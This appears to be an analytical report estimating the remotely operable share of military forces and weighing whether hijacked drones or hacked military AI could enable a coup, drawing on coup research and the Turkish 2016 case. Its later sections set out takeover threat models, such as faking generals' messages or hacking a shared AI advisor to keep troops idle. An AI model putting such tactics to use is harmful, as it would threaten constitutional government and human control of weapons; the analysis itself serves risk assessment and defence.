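| 5% | 31 | 11 | 6 |
| 10% | 23 | 8 | 5 |

High growth rates are hard to sustain. A force that buys 30 drones a year grows by 30 percent when it has 100 but by only 15 percent when it has 200. Losses also offset purchases, which is how the Reaper fleet could shrink while General Atomics was still delivering aircraft.

### Earlier targets and what happened to them

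In 2000, Congress set a goal for a third of American deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, to be uncrewed within ten years. The Pentagon had no such drones at the time, according to Gertler. The same law set a goal for a third of ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015. A law for fiscal year 2007 required the Pentagon to prefer uncrewed systems and to certify, before developing a new crewed one, that an uncrewed one could not do the job.

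Yearly spending on drones rose from $284 million in fiscal year 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2010, or about 28 percent a year, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan mainly needed aircraft that could watch people for hours. The main deep-strike project, J-UCAS, began as a modest drone and grew into a large, long-range one with a heavy payload. Its cost rose, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2006. By the end of 2010, the inventory included two aircraft of this kind, both Navy demonstrators. The Navy later turned the follow-on project into an uncrewed tanker.

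The Pentagon came much closer to its next target. In 2011 it planned to expand its fleet of large drones from about 340 in fiscal year 2012 to about 650 in 2021, counting Predators, Reapers, related Army drones and the unarmed Global Hawk family. The total probably reached 550 to 580, with about 350 Air Force Reapers, 200 Gray Eagles and up to 30 drones from the Global Hawk family.

The fleet has since shrunk to roughly 320 to 385 aircraft, about its size in 2012. It is still more powerful, because a Reaper can carry eight Hellfire missiles, compared with two for the Predator it replaced.

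| Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A third of US deep-strike aircraft uncrewed | 2010 | Two demonstrators |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles uncrewed | 2015 | Almost none |
| About 650 large US drones | 2021 | Probably 550–580, then a fall to 320–385 |
| Robots as 30% of Russian military equipment | 2025 | Depends on whether FPV drones count |
| Thousands of cheap US drones under the Replicator programme | August 2025 | Hundreds |
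| 30,000 robots in a British army of 120,000 | 2030s | Still ahead |

Russian officials set the 30 percent goal in the mid-2010s, with both ground robots and aircraft in mind. Their best-known armed robot, the Uran-9, did badly in Syria in 2018 because its operators repeatedly lost contact with it, twice for as long as an hour and a half. Russia now makes millions of FPV drones a year, so it has easily passed 30 percent by number of machines, but its tanks and armoured vehicles are still nearly all crewed.

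General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, suggested the British figure in a 2020 interview, more as a guess than a target.

### Large American drones

The US Air Force wants at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The two makers of these uncrewed jets, General Atomics and Anduril, have started production. By 2032 the Air Force also wants 500 of a cheaper drone, the Massed Modular Aircraft, which will eventually replace the Reaper. It expects the first 100 by 2029, whereas the original target for a Reaper successor was 20 in fiscal year 2031.

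In 2024, the Air Force secretary told Congress that the service planned to buy up to 2,000 CCAs for $25 million to $30 million each (Klare, 2025, *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*). That may still be the eventual goal, but buying even 500 will require much larger orders than the first one. The $996.5 million that the Air Force requested for 2027 would buy about 33 at $30 million each. To reach 500 over the following four budgets, it would then need to order an average of about 117 a year. The price might turn out lower, as officials say it has so far.

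The Air Force also plans to buy nearly 28,000 cheap cruise missiles over five years. They count as ammunition here, but they could carry out many of the same attacks as one-way attack drones.

### Small American drones

The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 under its Drone Dominance programme. It ordered about 30,000 after the first contest and plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the second, Harper reports. The two purchases would total about 90,000 drones, less than half of the goal, with two main contests remaining.

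Deliveries have been late. The Pentagon's order tracker listed 22,320 drones from the first contest, half due within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August 2026, more than five months later, companies had delivered 13,440 of them, or 60 percent, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Only three of the 11 companies had delivered their full orders.

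Those deliveries averaged about 2,500 a month. At that rate, the 60,000 drones from the second contest would take two years to deliver. Reaching 200,000 by the end of 2027 would require almost five times that rate. Defense Secretary Hegseth still spoke in October of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", according to Oliverio. He may have been counting orders as well as deliveries.

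The delay is likely due to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China, since American law restricts the use of Chinese parts in military drones. Roblin points out that officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to encourage companies to make more parts. If that works, deliveries could speed up a lot. One company, Neros, completed its order of 2,400 drones in July and received another for 2,000.

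Longer-range attack drones are likely to spread too. The office that sent about 1,300 of them to the Middle East this year plans to expand deliveries of uncrewed systems to American forces in the Pacific and Europe, Seapower reports.

### Uncrewed ships

The US Navy has operated about the same number of ships for 20 years, even though its shipbuilding budget doubled. It now has 291 "battle force" ships, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Because the crewed fleet has grown so little, even a few dozen uncrewed vessels would noticeably raise the remote share.

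The US Navy wants 450 vessels by 2031, of which 83, or 18 percent, would be uncrewed, according to Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). Some of the 83 would be large underwater drones, and not all would carry weapons. ExecutiveGov puts the planned total for 2027 at 395, so the fleet would grow by 55 in four years. The Navy wants to buy 63 uncrewed vessels over its five-year plan, enough to account for the whole increase.

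Most of those purchases come late in the plan. The Navy requested 34 crewed ships and five uncrewed vessels for 2027, according to *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump’s ‘Golden Fleet’* (Schuler, 2026). It would have to buy the other 58 uncrewed vessels over the following four years, or nearly 15 a year.

The US Navy ordered 30 medium uncrewed ships in September 2026, after persistently struggling to build such a fleet (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, 2026). Three companies won the orders after tests at sea (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026). Klare describes the type as a missile-armed ship of up to 60 metres. One Navy drone boat set out on its first deployment in October (Seck, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, 2026).

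Cost and competition for engines could hold the plan back. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the whole shipbuilding plan would cost about $54 billion a year (Ceder, 2026, *Navy’s 2027 shipbuilding plan would cost $54B a year, federal agency says*). Steckler finds that builders of uncrewed ships are competing for engines with AI data centres, which use the same engine models in their generators.

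### Army helicopters

In July 2025, General James Rainey, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, told Business Insider that the Army wanted its aircraft fleet to go from about 90 percent crewed to about 90 percent uncrewed. That means raising the ratio of uncrewed to crewed aircraft 81-fold. If the crewed fleet stayed the same size and the uncrewed fleet grew 30 percent a year, this would take almost 17 years. But if small drones count, the Army has probably met the goal already. It has about 3,900 crewed aircraft and perhaps 30,000 to 100,000 drones, which would make the fleet 88 to 96 percent uncrewed.

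The Army is also cutting its crewed aviation. It plans to remove 6,500 aviation posts over two years, about a fifth of the branch (Ferrari, *The Army is leading on unmanned aviation. Who will follow?*, an opinion article that urges the other services to do the same). It is also closing 11 air cavalry squadrons, most of which fly the old AH-64D Apache (Molinelli, 2025, *The evolution of US Army Aviation*). The active force will keep its 408 newer Apaches.

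Some of the savings will go to speeding up another crewed aircraft, the MV-75 tiltrotor, which is now due in 2030, a year early (Herlick 2026, *Maj. Gen. Gill outlines Army Aviation transformation at AUSA Luncheon*). Major General Clair Gill, who runs the Army's aviation centre, said in 2025 that drones should add to crewed aircraft rather than replace them (U.S. Army, *Army Aviation leader urges branch to embrace change*). The Army's actions fit Gill's description better than Rainey's.

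### Budgets and new commands

The Pentagon has asked for far more money for drones than it has ever spent on them, but some of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. The $50 billion that Hegseth wants would come through reconciliation, and he describes it as a one-time investment. Oliverio points out that this $50 billion is separate from the $53.6 billion in the 2027 request, and that the Pentagon might not spend all of the $50 billion on drones.

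The Pentagon might buy more drones even if Congress doesn't pass the reconciliation funding. In June 2026, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it could buy fewer costly weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. If it bought fewer crewed machines as well as more drones, both changes would raise the remote share.

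One-time funding can buy a stock of drones, but it won't keep factories producing them for a decade. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues instead for steady yearly increases, including for drones. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the committee's bill takes nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending on many kinds of weapons and moves it into the regular budget.

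The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, to speed up the use of robotic weapons in all the services. The command needs legislation and is due to start by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways to connect soldiers with the companies that supply them (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). Each service will create new specialist careers.

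A day later, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and put one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

Neither command adds machines by itself. Their main effect may be to create senior officers whose careers depend on drones, as other officers' careers have long depended on pilots. They might also lead more units to share control networks, which would make more weapons network-reachable without new purchases.

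### Ukraine, Russia, China and Britain

Ukraine's output of FPV drones has probably more than doubled every year. Ukraine planned to make one million in 2024 and will make 8 to 9 million in 2026. Growth was slower than the near-tripling each year that these figures imply, because Ukraine made more than it planned in 2024. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, according to Steckler. Its target of 20 million drones of all types a year is double the present rate.

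Russia planned to make about 70 percent more FPV drones in 2026 than in 2025. Its drone troops are growing faster. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, they made up about 7 percent of Russia's active troops at the start of 2026 and will make up about 13 percent by the end.

Chinese drones make up more than 80 percent of the world's commercial market, but China publishes no target for its own forces, so deliveries cannot be compared with a plan.

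Britain's 2025 defence review set a mix for the army of 20 percent crewed machines, 40 percent reusable uncrewed machines and 40 percent expendable weapons, which include shells and missiles as well as one-way drones. Excluding the expendable weapons, two-thirds of the army's machines would be uncrewed. So far, Britain has been replacing old drones more than adding to its fleet. In 2025 the army retired its largest drone, the unarmed Watchkeeper, and the air force replaced about ten Reapers with a newer version, of which it has ordered 16.

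### Converting crewed machines

Converting a crewed machine to remote operation raises the remote share more than building a new remote machine does, because it also removes a machine from the crewed side. A force with 10 remote machines and 90 crewed ones could reach half remote by building 80 more remote machines or by converting 40 crewed ones.

For decades, the US Air Force has converted old fighters into drones to use as targets in missile tests. BAE Systems had converted more than 300 F-4 Phantoms by 2013. Boeing won a contract to convert F-16s in 2010 and flew one without a pilot aboard in 2013, and the converted jets were in service by 2016. The Air Force planned to convert more than 100 F-16s. Each conversion took several months and cost roughly $1 million to $2 million, not counting the jet itself. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) at $30 million costs at least 15 times as much.

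These cheap conversions have not produced a robot fighter force because a target has to do much less than a fighter. The QF-16, the drone version, is unarmed, and controllers fly it by radio over specially equipped test ranges. To fight far from home, it would need weapons, a long-distance link and software to handle both. It would still need a runway and mechanics who can maintain an ageing jet.

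China seems to have gone further in converting old fighters into drones. At an air show in Changchun in September 2025, it displayed a J-6, a fighter based on a 1950s Soviet design, with its guns and ejection seat removed and an automatic flight control system installed. American analysts estimated in early 2026 that China had at least 200 of these drones at bases near Taiwan. The conversions are probably cheap, because China built thousands of J-6s and has retired them, but the cost isn't publicly known.

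If the estimate is right, China has more of these converted jets near Taiwan than the US Air Force has Reapers. Unlike Reapers, they would probably fly a preset route and crash into a target or draw fire from Taiwan's air defences. Other countries have used old or simple aircraft in a similar way. Azerbaijan sent pilotless An-2 biplanes over Armenian positions in 2020, and Ukraine has turned light sport aircraft into one-way attack drones that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

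Conversion could become much more common if the US Army installs the kit it is testing in its whole Black Hawk fleet. In 2025 the manufacturer, Sikorsky, also showed an older Black Hawk converted in about ten months by replacing the cockpit with cargo doors, but it has not published a price. If the Army converted 500 Black Hawks, they would outnumber all its large armed drones, but the armed share would barely change because they would be transports.

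Ground vehicles have been harder to convert. In 2023, Russia filled some old armoured vehicles with explosives and sent them towards Ukrainian lines without crews. The US Army planned an "optionally manned" replacement for its Bradley fighting vehicle, but dropped those words from the name in 2023. The new design has a crew of two.

### Barriers to adoption and the pull of war

Steckler describes eight barriers that slow the American military's adoption of autonomous drones. He expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of them, but thinks the technical, industrial and integration problems would take time to solve even with plenty of money.

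| Barrier | Example | Would a major war lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the most capable computers | Only slowly |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing an ageing drone with Apaches until 2025, although some units left it at home | Yes |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one loitering munition | Yes |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force retiring an old drone | Yes |
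| Industry | One manufacturer says avoiding Chinese parts makes drones 100 times dearer | Only slowly |
| Testing | The MQ-8C helicopter drone took seven years from contract to approval | Yes |
| Integration | An FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective | Partly |
| Human oversight | Permission to fire took up to an hour in Afghanistan | Partly |

The war has sped up Ukraine's adoption of drones. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted FPV drones as too crude, but they gave in to demand from the front. Testing and approving a new system used to take one to two years and can now take two weeks. An air force can't just abandon a $30 million jet that doesn't work, but a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using any drone that doesn't.

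The Iran war had a more mixed effect on the United States. In summer 2025, the Pentagon gave SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, a $30 million contract for a one-way attack drone, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. But the war also destroyed at least 45 Reapers, and the first Drone Dominance orders still missed their delivery dates. This fits Steckler's view that the barriers stay high in a limited war.

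The barriers he describes apply more to autonomous weapons than to remote control. A drone with a human pilot doesn't have to recognise its own targets, so armies can add such drones well before they solve those technical problems. War also favours cheap drones, because factories can expand production in months, while a new jet or ship takes years. The fastest growth is therefore likely to be in short-range drones, which are the hardest for an outsider to command.

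### Growth by type of machine

| Type | Recent growth | Planned growth |
|---|---|---|
| Large armed drones, United States | A sharp fall since 2022 | About 25% a year to 2032 |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine | Probably more than doubling each year | Another doubling |
| Small attack drones, United States | From very few to 13,440 delivered in the main programme | More than 200,000 by 2027 |
| Uncrewed naval vessels, United States | First large order in 2026 | About 33% a year, from roughly 20 to 83 in 2031 |
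| Ground robots, Ukraine | Monthly missions up fourfold from January to October 2026 | 50,000 robots in 2026 |

The figure for large American drones is based on the Air Force getting 500 CCAs and 500 Massed Modular Aircraft by 2032. Counting the drones it has now, minus any Reapers it retires, the United States would then have about 1,170 to 1,355. If the number of crewed machines stayed the same and all the new drones were armed and network-reachable, these would be 6 to 17 percent of its major weapons. If only half of the new drones arrived, the share would be about 4 to 11 percent. All 83 naval vessels would add at most one percentage point.

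If large drones kept growing by 25 percent a year after 2032, they would make up half of the total between about 2039 and 2044. At $30 million each, the extra aircraft would cost $160 billion to $470 billion, or roughly $22 billion to $39 billion a year. The Air Force's entire 2027 request for buying aircraft is about $31 billion, so that growth would probably mean giving up most new crewed aircraft.

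Better links on small drones could raise the network-reachable share much sooner. Satellite links on 1 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones would give it about 7,000 network-reachable weapons, or about 14,000 if it doubled its output as planned. The larger figure is more than ten times the number of large armed drones the United States would have if all its plans for 2032 succeeded.

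## Would control of a small remote share be enough to seize power?

Outsiders who took over a few percent of a state's weapons probably could not seize power with those weapons alone, mainly because hijacking machines would do little to persuade soldiers and police officers to join them or stand aside. The small share is a lesser obstacle, since coups have succeeded with a far smaller one.

### The sceptical argument

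The argument that this route to power would fail goes as follows:

1. Taking over a state's networks gives an intruder only the network-reachable part of its force.
2. That part is small.
3. A small part of a state's force cannot defeat the rest or govern against it.
4. A group therefore cannot seize a country this way.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but people have defended or raised parts of it. In Forethought's April 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar accepted that militaries had too few autonomous systems for hacking to achieve a coup. Daniel Filan told Davidson in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that if Davidson had a third of the military and Filan had two-thirds, "I would naively think that I could beat you".

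The claim that only a small share of major weapons can be reached remotely holds up well for now, with estimates of 2 to 5 percent for American weapons and 1 to 5 percent worldwide. It is much more doubtful that such a small share couldn't defeat the rest.

### Coups by very small groups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, each usually several hundred soldiers, when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. They also cite smaller cases from political scientist Erica De Bruin's 2020 book on coups. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

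In their other example, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, but French troops put him back in office within days. This weakens the example, because the plotters had not kept everyone else from intervening. All three countries also had small armies. According to DW, coups succeed about half the time overall, but more often in smaller and less advanced societies.

These cases still show that plotters don't always need to outgun the rest of the army. The Forethought paper concludes that an army could be at risk well before it automated all its forces. It adds that someone who failed to gain control of military AI systems might still stop those systems from opposing a coup.

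They give two reasons why one attacker might break into many systems at once. A small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at hacking than anyone else's. And if AI from a single developer designed most military systems, those systems might all share the same few flaws.

AI has become much better at hacking since they wrote. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release for that reason. But the United States has fewer large armed drones than it had in early 2025, so an intruder with better hacking tools would not yet have more of these weapons to command.

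### What soldiers expect each other to do

The political scientist Naunihal Singh has a theory of how a handful of people can defeat an army. For his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, he studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed many officers involved in them.

Singh found that officers in a coup mostly chose the side they expected to win, partly out of self-interest and partly to protect their soldiers, according to a review by Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Singh rejects older accounts of a coup as a battle, which the more capable side wins, or as a violent election, in which officers choose the side they agree with. Both sides want to rule the country rather than ruin it, so a side that starts to lose usually surrenders or flees.

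When a coup begins, a few people are plotting, a few are firmly loyal to the government, and most of the military is "sitting in the middle", as Singh put it in *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016). The plotters try to convince this group that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described one way to do this. A plotter calls the top generals together and announces that they have all agreed to a coup. Some may be hearing of it for the first time, but if nobody objects, each has reason to think the others support it.

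A simple calculation shows why a general might keep quiet. Suppose he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. If he resists and it succeeds, he pays a cost *R*, such as prison. If he stands aside and it fails, he pays a smaller cost *S*, such as a lost promotion. Resisting is the better choice for him only if:

*p* × *R* < (1 − *p*) × *S*, which means *p* < *S* ÷ (*R* + *S*)

If prison is ten times as bad as the lost promotion, he should resist only when the coup's chance of success is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The plotters can therefore deter him by convincing him that their chance is higher than that, even if he thinks they will probably fail.

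The result can change if standing aside carries an extra penalty *D*, because he thinks it is wrong or because his colleagues would despise him. With *R* = 10, *S* = 1 and *D* = 5, he should resist as long as the coup's chance of success is below 6 in 11, or about 55 percent.

Orbach mainly criticises Singh for giving too little weight to beliefs of this kind. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to support them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Officers considered him divine, so even those who sympathised with the rebels could no longer back them. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, where soldiers may have cared less about who governed than soldiers elsewhere do.

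Davidson used Singh's theory to answer Filan. He agreed that two-thirds of an army would defeat the other third if the soldiers in the larger group knew they were all on the same side, but said a tenth might win if the rest were unsure about one another. He said the same could be true of machines, because 10 percent that were secretly loyal to a plotter would be enough to seize power if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

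In that example, software controls the other 90 percent of the army. In today's armies, the rest of the force is nearly all people, who can't be programmed to do nothing.

### Turkey's failed coup

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The General Staff later said that 1.5 percent of the armed forces took part, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish military says just 1.5 percent of armed forces involved* (2016). That is about as small as the share of a country's force that outsiders might reach over a network, which makes the coup attempt a useful comparison.

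| | Used in the coup | Share of Turkey's total |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 8,651 | 1.5% |
| Planes | 35, including 24 fighters | 7% |
| Helicopters | 37, including 8 attack helicopters | 8% |
| Armoured vehicles | 246, including 74 tanks | 2.7% |
| Naval vessels | 3 | Not given |

The armed forces had 570,111 personnel that month, according to Bianet, so those outside the plot outnumbered the plotters by about 65 to 1.

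The General Staff's count of 8,651 participants may be too low, because the General Staff had an interest in making the plot look small. Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt* reports that the authorities had detained 10,012 soldiers by late July, about 1.8 percent of the military, though some of them may have been innocent. The count could also overstate support for the coup, because a third of the 8,651 were conscripts or cadets, and some probably didn't know what they were taking part in.

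The plot seems to have involved a much larger share of commanders. *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017) reports that authorities arrested 151 of Turkey's 358 generals and admirals, or 42 percent. Even if many of these arrests were unjustified, the plotters had far more influence in the army than a group of hackers would.

The coup began at about 10 p.m., when fighter jets flew over Ankara and tanks blocked the bridges in Istanbul. Soldiers raided the hotel where Erdoğan had been staying, but he had already left. Just after midnight he appeared on television by video call and asked people to go into the streets. Religious officials told the imams of more than 86,000 mosques to call for resistance over their loudspeakers.

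People then blocked the army. In one district of Ankara, the ruling party contacted 105,000 members within half an hour, and thousands of people stopped the tanks at the local base from leaving. In Istanbul, local authorities parked 6,000 trucks and earthmovers across roads and helicopter landing sites. Some soldiers gave up their weapons rather than shoot at civilians, while others killed people with gunfire or tanks. By early morning it was clear that most of the military would not join the coup, and hundreds of soldiers surrendered.

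The coup's failure supports the sceptic's conclusion but not the claim that a small force loses because the rest of the army defeats it. The dead included 173 civilians and 62 police officers but only five soldiers who opposed the coup, which suggests that most of the army did little fighting. Esen and Gumuscu argue that the crowds, the media and the opposition parties kept undecided officers from joining. They add that nobody can know how a coup led by more senior officers would have gone.

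In *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*, Luttwak (2016) blames two practical mistakes. The plotters didn't capture or kill the head of government first, and they left loyal tanks, helicopters and jets able to move. This fits well with Singh's theory, because the president's live television appearance was clear proof that the coup had not yet succeeded.

Turkey fits two of Singh's more specific claims less well. He advises plotters to seize the main broadcasters and thinks street protests rarely matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that several coups, including the one in Turkey, failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting. The Turkish plotters used their airtime badly, since they issued a statement in the name of an anonymous council and no leader appeared. But Orbach is right that seizing one station achieves much less when a president can reach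 the country by phone, and that the crowds mattered.

### Could machines create the same expectation?

Hijacked drones would have some advantages over the Turkish plotters' soldiers. They wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd or surrender when the coup seemed lost. They could also attack the head of government, whom Luttwak says plotters should deal with first. DW suggests that the night might have gone very differently if the helicopter team sent after Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. An armed drone already circling above the hotel might have reached him in time.

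But killing a president doesn't put the killers in charge. In most countries a deputy or the speaker of parliament would take over, and the army would have a clear reason to obey that person instead.

Soldiers watching a coup want to know what other soldiers will do. If they see a column of tanks, they can infer that its crews have joined, and perhaps their commander too, but they learn very little about other soldiers from a hijacked drone firing on parliament. Once officers learned that the drone had been hacked, they would have good reason to expect the attack to end soon, because technicians can cut its link and ground crews can refuse to refuel or rearm it. The general in the calculation above would think the coup had little chance, and anger at the attack would strengthen his sense of duty to resist.

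The Turkish case suggests that air power alone isn't very effective at making people submit. The plotters had a much larger share of the country's aircraft than of its troops, and their forces attacked parliament and the intelligence agency, but people kept coming into the streets.

Intruders could try to hide that they had no soldiers by faking messages from generals announcing that the army had changed sides, and using the drones to make the messages believable. This might work for an hour or two, but it would be hard to keep up once the real generals appeared on television or walked into their own headquarters. The intruders would have nobody on the ground to stop the generals from doing so.

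Hacking would be far more useful to plotters who already had some troops. A general with three loyal battalions could use it to ground other units' aircraft and cut off the president's communications. This might have corrected two of the Turkish plotters' main failures. The soldiers would show that people had joined the coup, and the hacking would keep others from responding. The sceptical argument doesn't rule this out, because an intruder can disable many machines that can't be operated remotely.

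If an army were made up mostly of robots, plotters who controlled enough of them would not need to persuade many soldiers, because the machines would act on their programming.

### Holding the country afterwards

Plotters can seize a capital in one night, but to govern the country they need people working in every town every day. DW argues that even if the Turkish coup had succeeded at first, the plotters would have had trouble keeping control without a long and bloody conflict.

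The best-known estimate of how many people this takes comes from Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He argues that the number depends mainly on the size of the population rather than the number of armed opponents, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people. He compared cases by counting soldiers and police combined per 1,000 inhabitants. Britain used about 20 per 1,000 in both Malaya in the early 1950s and Northern Ireland.

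Turkey had about 80 million people in 2016. At 20 per 1,000, holding the whole country against serious resistance would take 80,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000, or 1.6 million people. Quinlivan's other cases give lower figures:

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Equivalent for Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday policing in the United States | 2.3 | 184,000 |
| Indian campaign against militants in Punjab | 5.7 | 456,000 |
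| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 528,000 |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 1.6 million |

The plotters had 8,651 people, or about 0.1 per 1,000 residents. Even ordinary policing at the American rate would have needed 21 times as many. The entire Turkish military had only about 7 per 1,000, so it would have needed substantial help from the police to reach Quinlivan's highest ratio.

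Starting with the capital wouldn't avoid the problem. Ankara had about 5 million people, so the same ratio would require 100,000 personnel. Quinlivan warns that a foreign force loses credibility if it doesn't quickly bring visible order to a capital, and the same is probably true of coup plotters.

Better surveillance could reduce these numbers. If drones and cameras let one person do the work of five, which is optimistic, 1.6 million would fall to 320,000, still 37 times as many people as the Turkish plotters had.

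This calculation doesn't apply to every coup. The ten soldiers in Ghana, for example, didn't police the country themselves. Once a coup succeeds, the existing army, police and civil service usually keep working, and most people obey them. A new government needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 people only if much of the population resists, and it can use the old government's forces to reach that number. Hackers with no public standing would find it much harder to get those forces to work for them.

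Cooperation can also end after a group seizes power. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. He thinks very advanced AI could weaken this check by replacing workers who refuse to cooperate.

### How reliable is 20 per 1,000?

Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and he doesn't claim that reaching a given ratio guarantees success. The ratio also depends on whom we count. His figure for Malaya leaves out a part-time Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom had weapons or were active at the same time. Including all of them would raise the ratio from 20 to 58 per 1,000.

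Other researchers dispute the figure more directly. The foreword to *Boots on the Ground* (McGrath, 2006), a US Army study of seven military operations, says that the 20 per 1,000 standard rests on "questionable assumptions" and warns against treating any historical average as a guarantee. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that the number of troops needed depends on strategy, and that protecting a population takes more troops than hunting insurgents.

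The Dupuy Institute disagrees with Quinlivan and counts government troops per insurgent instead. It analysed 83 insurgencies and similar conflicts and found that outcomes closely followed this ratio. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won.

The two rules can give very different answers. If 10,000 Turks had taken up arms against a new government, ten troops for each would be 100,000, far below Quinlivan's 1.6 million. The two figures would match if 160,000 had taken up arms. Both rules are based largely on wars against guerrillas, so they are little help in estimating the force needed against a general strike or a huge unarmed crowd.

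A plan that relies on machines alone would still fail, however these disagreements are resolved. Even the lowest figure in the table is 184,000 people for ordinary police work, which drones mostly cannot do.

### Could intruders use crewed forces too?

The network-reachable share doesn't account for the possibility that intruders might get crewed forces to help them. In one Forethought scenario, most military personnel rely on the same AI system for advice. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already complete. The officers then seize key buildings, and hardly anyone in the military resists.

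A sceptic can answer that a forged order has no more authority than a real one. South Korean commanders received real orders from their president in December 2024, and many of their soldiers were slow to obey. Crews can also check a suspicious order by phone or ask a commander in person, and a deception is harder to maintain the more people it involves.

This answer works well against an order to attack parliament, but much less well against an order to do nothing. A soldier who would refuse to shoot at lawmakers might readily obey a fake message telling everyone to stay in barracks until the situation was clear. The order isn't obviously illegal, obeying it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know who will win, and the deception might only need to last one night.

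False information has helped to stop a stronger force before. In the 1991 Soviet coup, the plotters had far more military power than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Orbach, summarising Singh, writes that Yeltsin's side spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became so unsure of their own troops that they called off an attack on parliament.

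However, Yeltsin was also the elected president of Russia, and people could see who would govern if he won. Intruders who kept every soldier in barracks would still need someone to take office and get the rest of the state to obey. This gives the sceptic a reasonable answer to the objection, but it depends on people discovering the deception before the plotters gain real supporters, which a low network-reachable share does not ensure.

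### What if the plotter is the president?

A president can already order people to use weapons, so he doesn't need to hack them. The sceptic can fairly limit the argument to outsiders, but that leaves out some of the people who worry Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar most. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

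The sceptic's better reply is that the right to give orders does not guarantee control, as President Yoon found in South Korea. Davidson told AXRP that a president would find it very hard to get American troops' active help in a coup, because they strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too.

Remote weapons could make it easier for a president to work around people who would refuse illegal orders. The US Air Force's 56 Reaper patrols have only 112 pilots and sensor operators at the controls at any moment. Maintainers preparing an aircraft might see nothing unusual about the flight, so a president might need only a few willing crews to carry out an illegal strike. The president would still need many more people to occupy buildings and arrest opponents.

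Autonomous weapons would not even need willing crews. Davidson suggests that current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions. Forethought's study proposes dividing control of such weapons among many officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons. A president's ability to seize power therefore depends less on how much of the force outsiders can access than on how much he could use without anyone else's consent.
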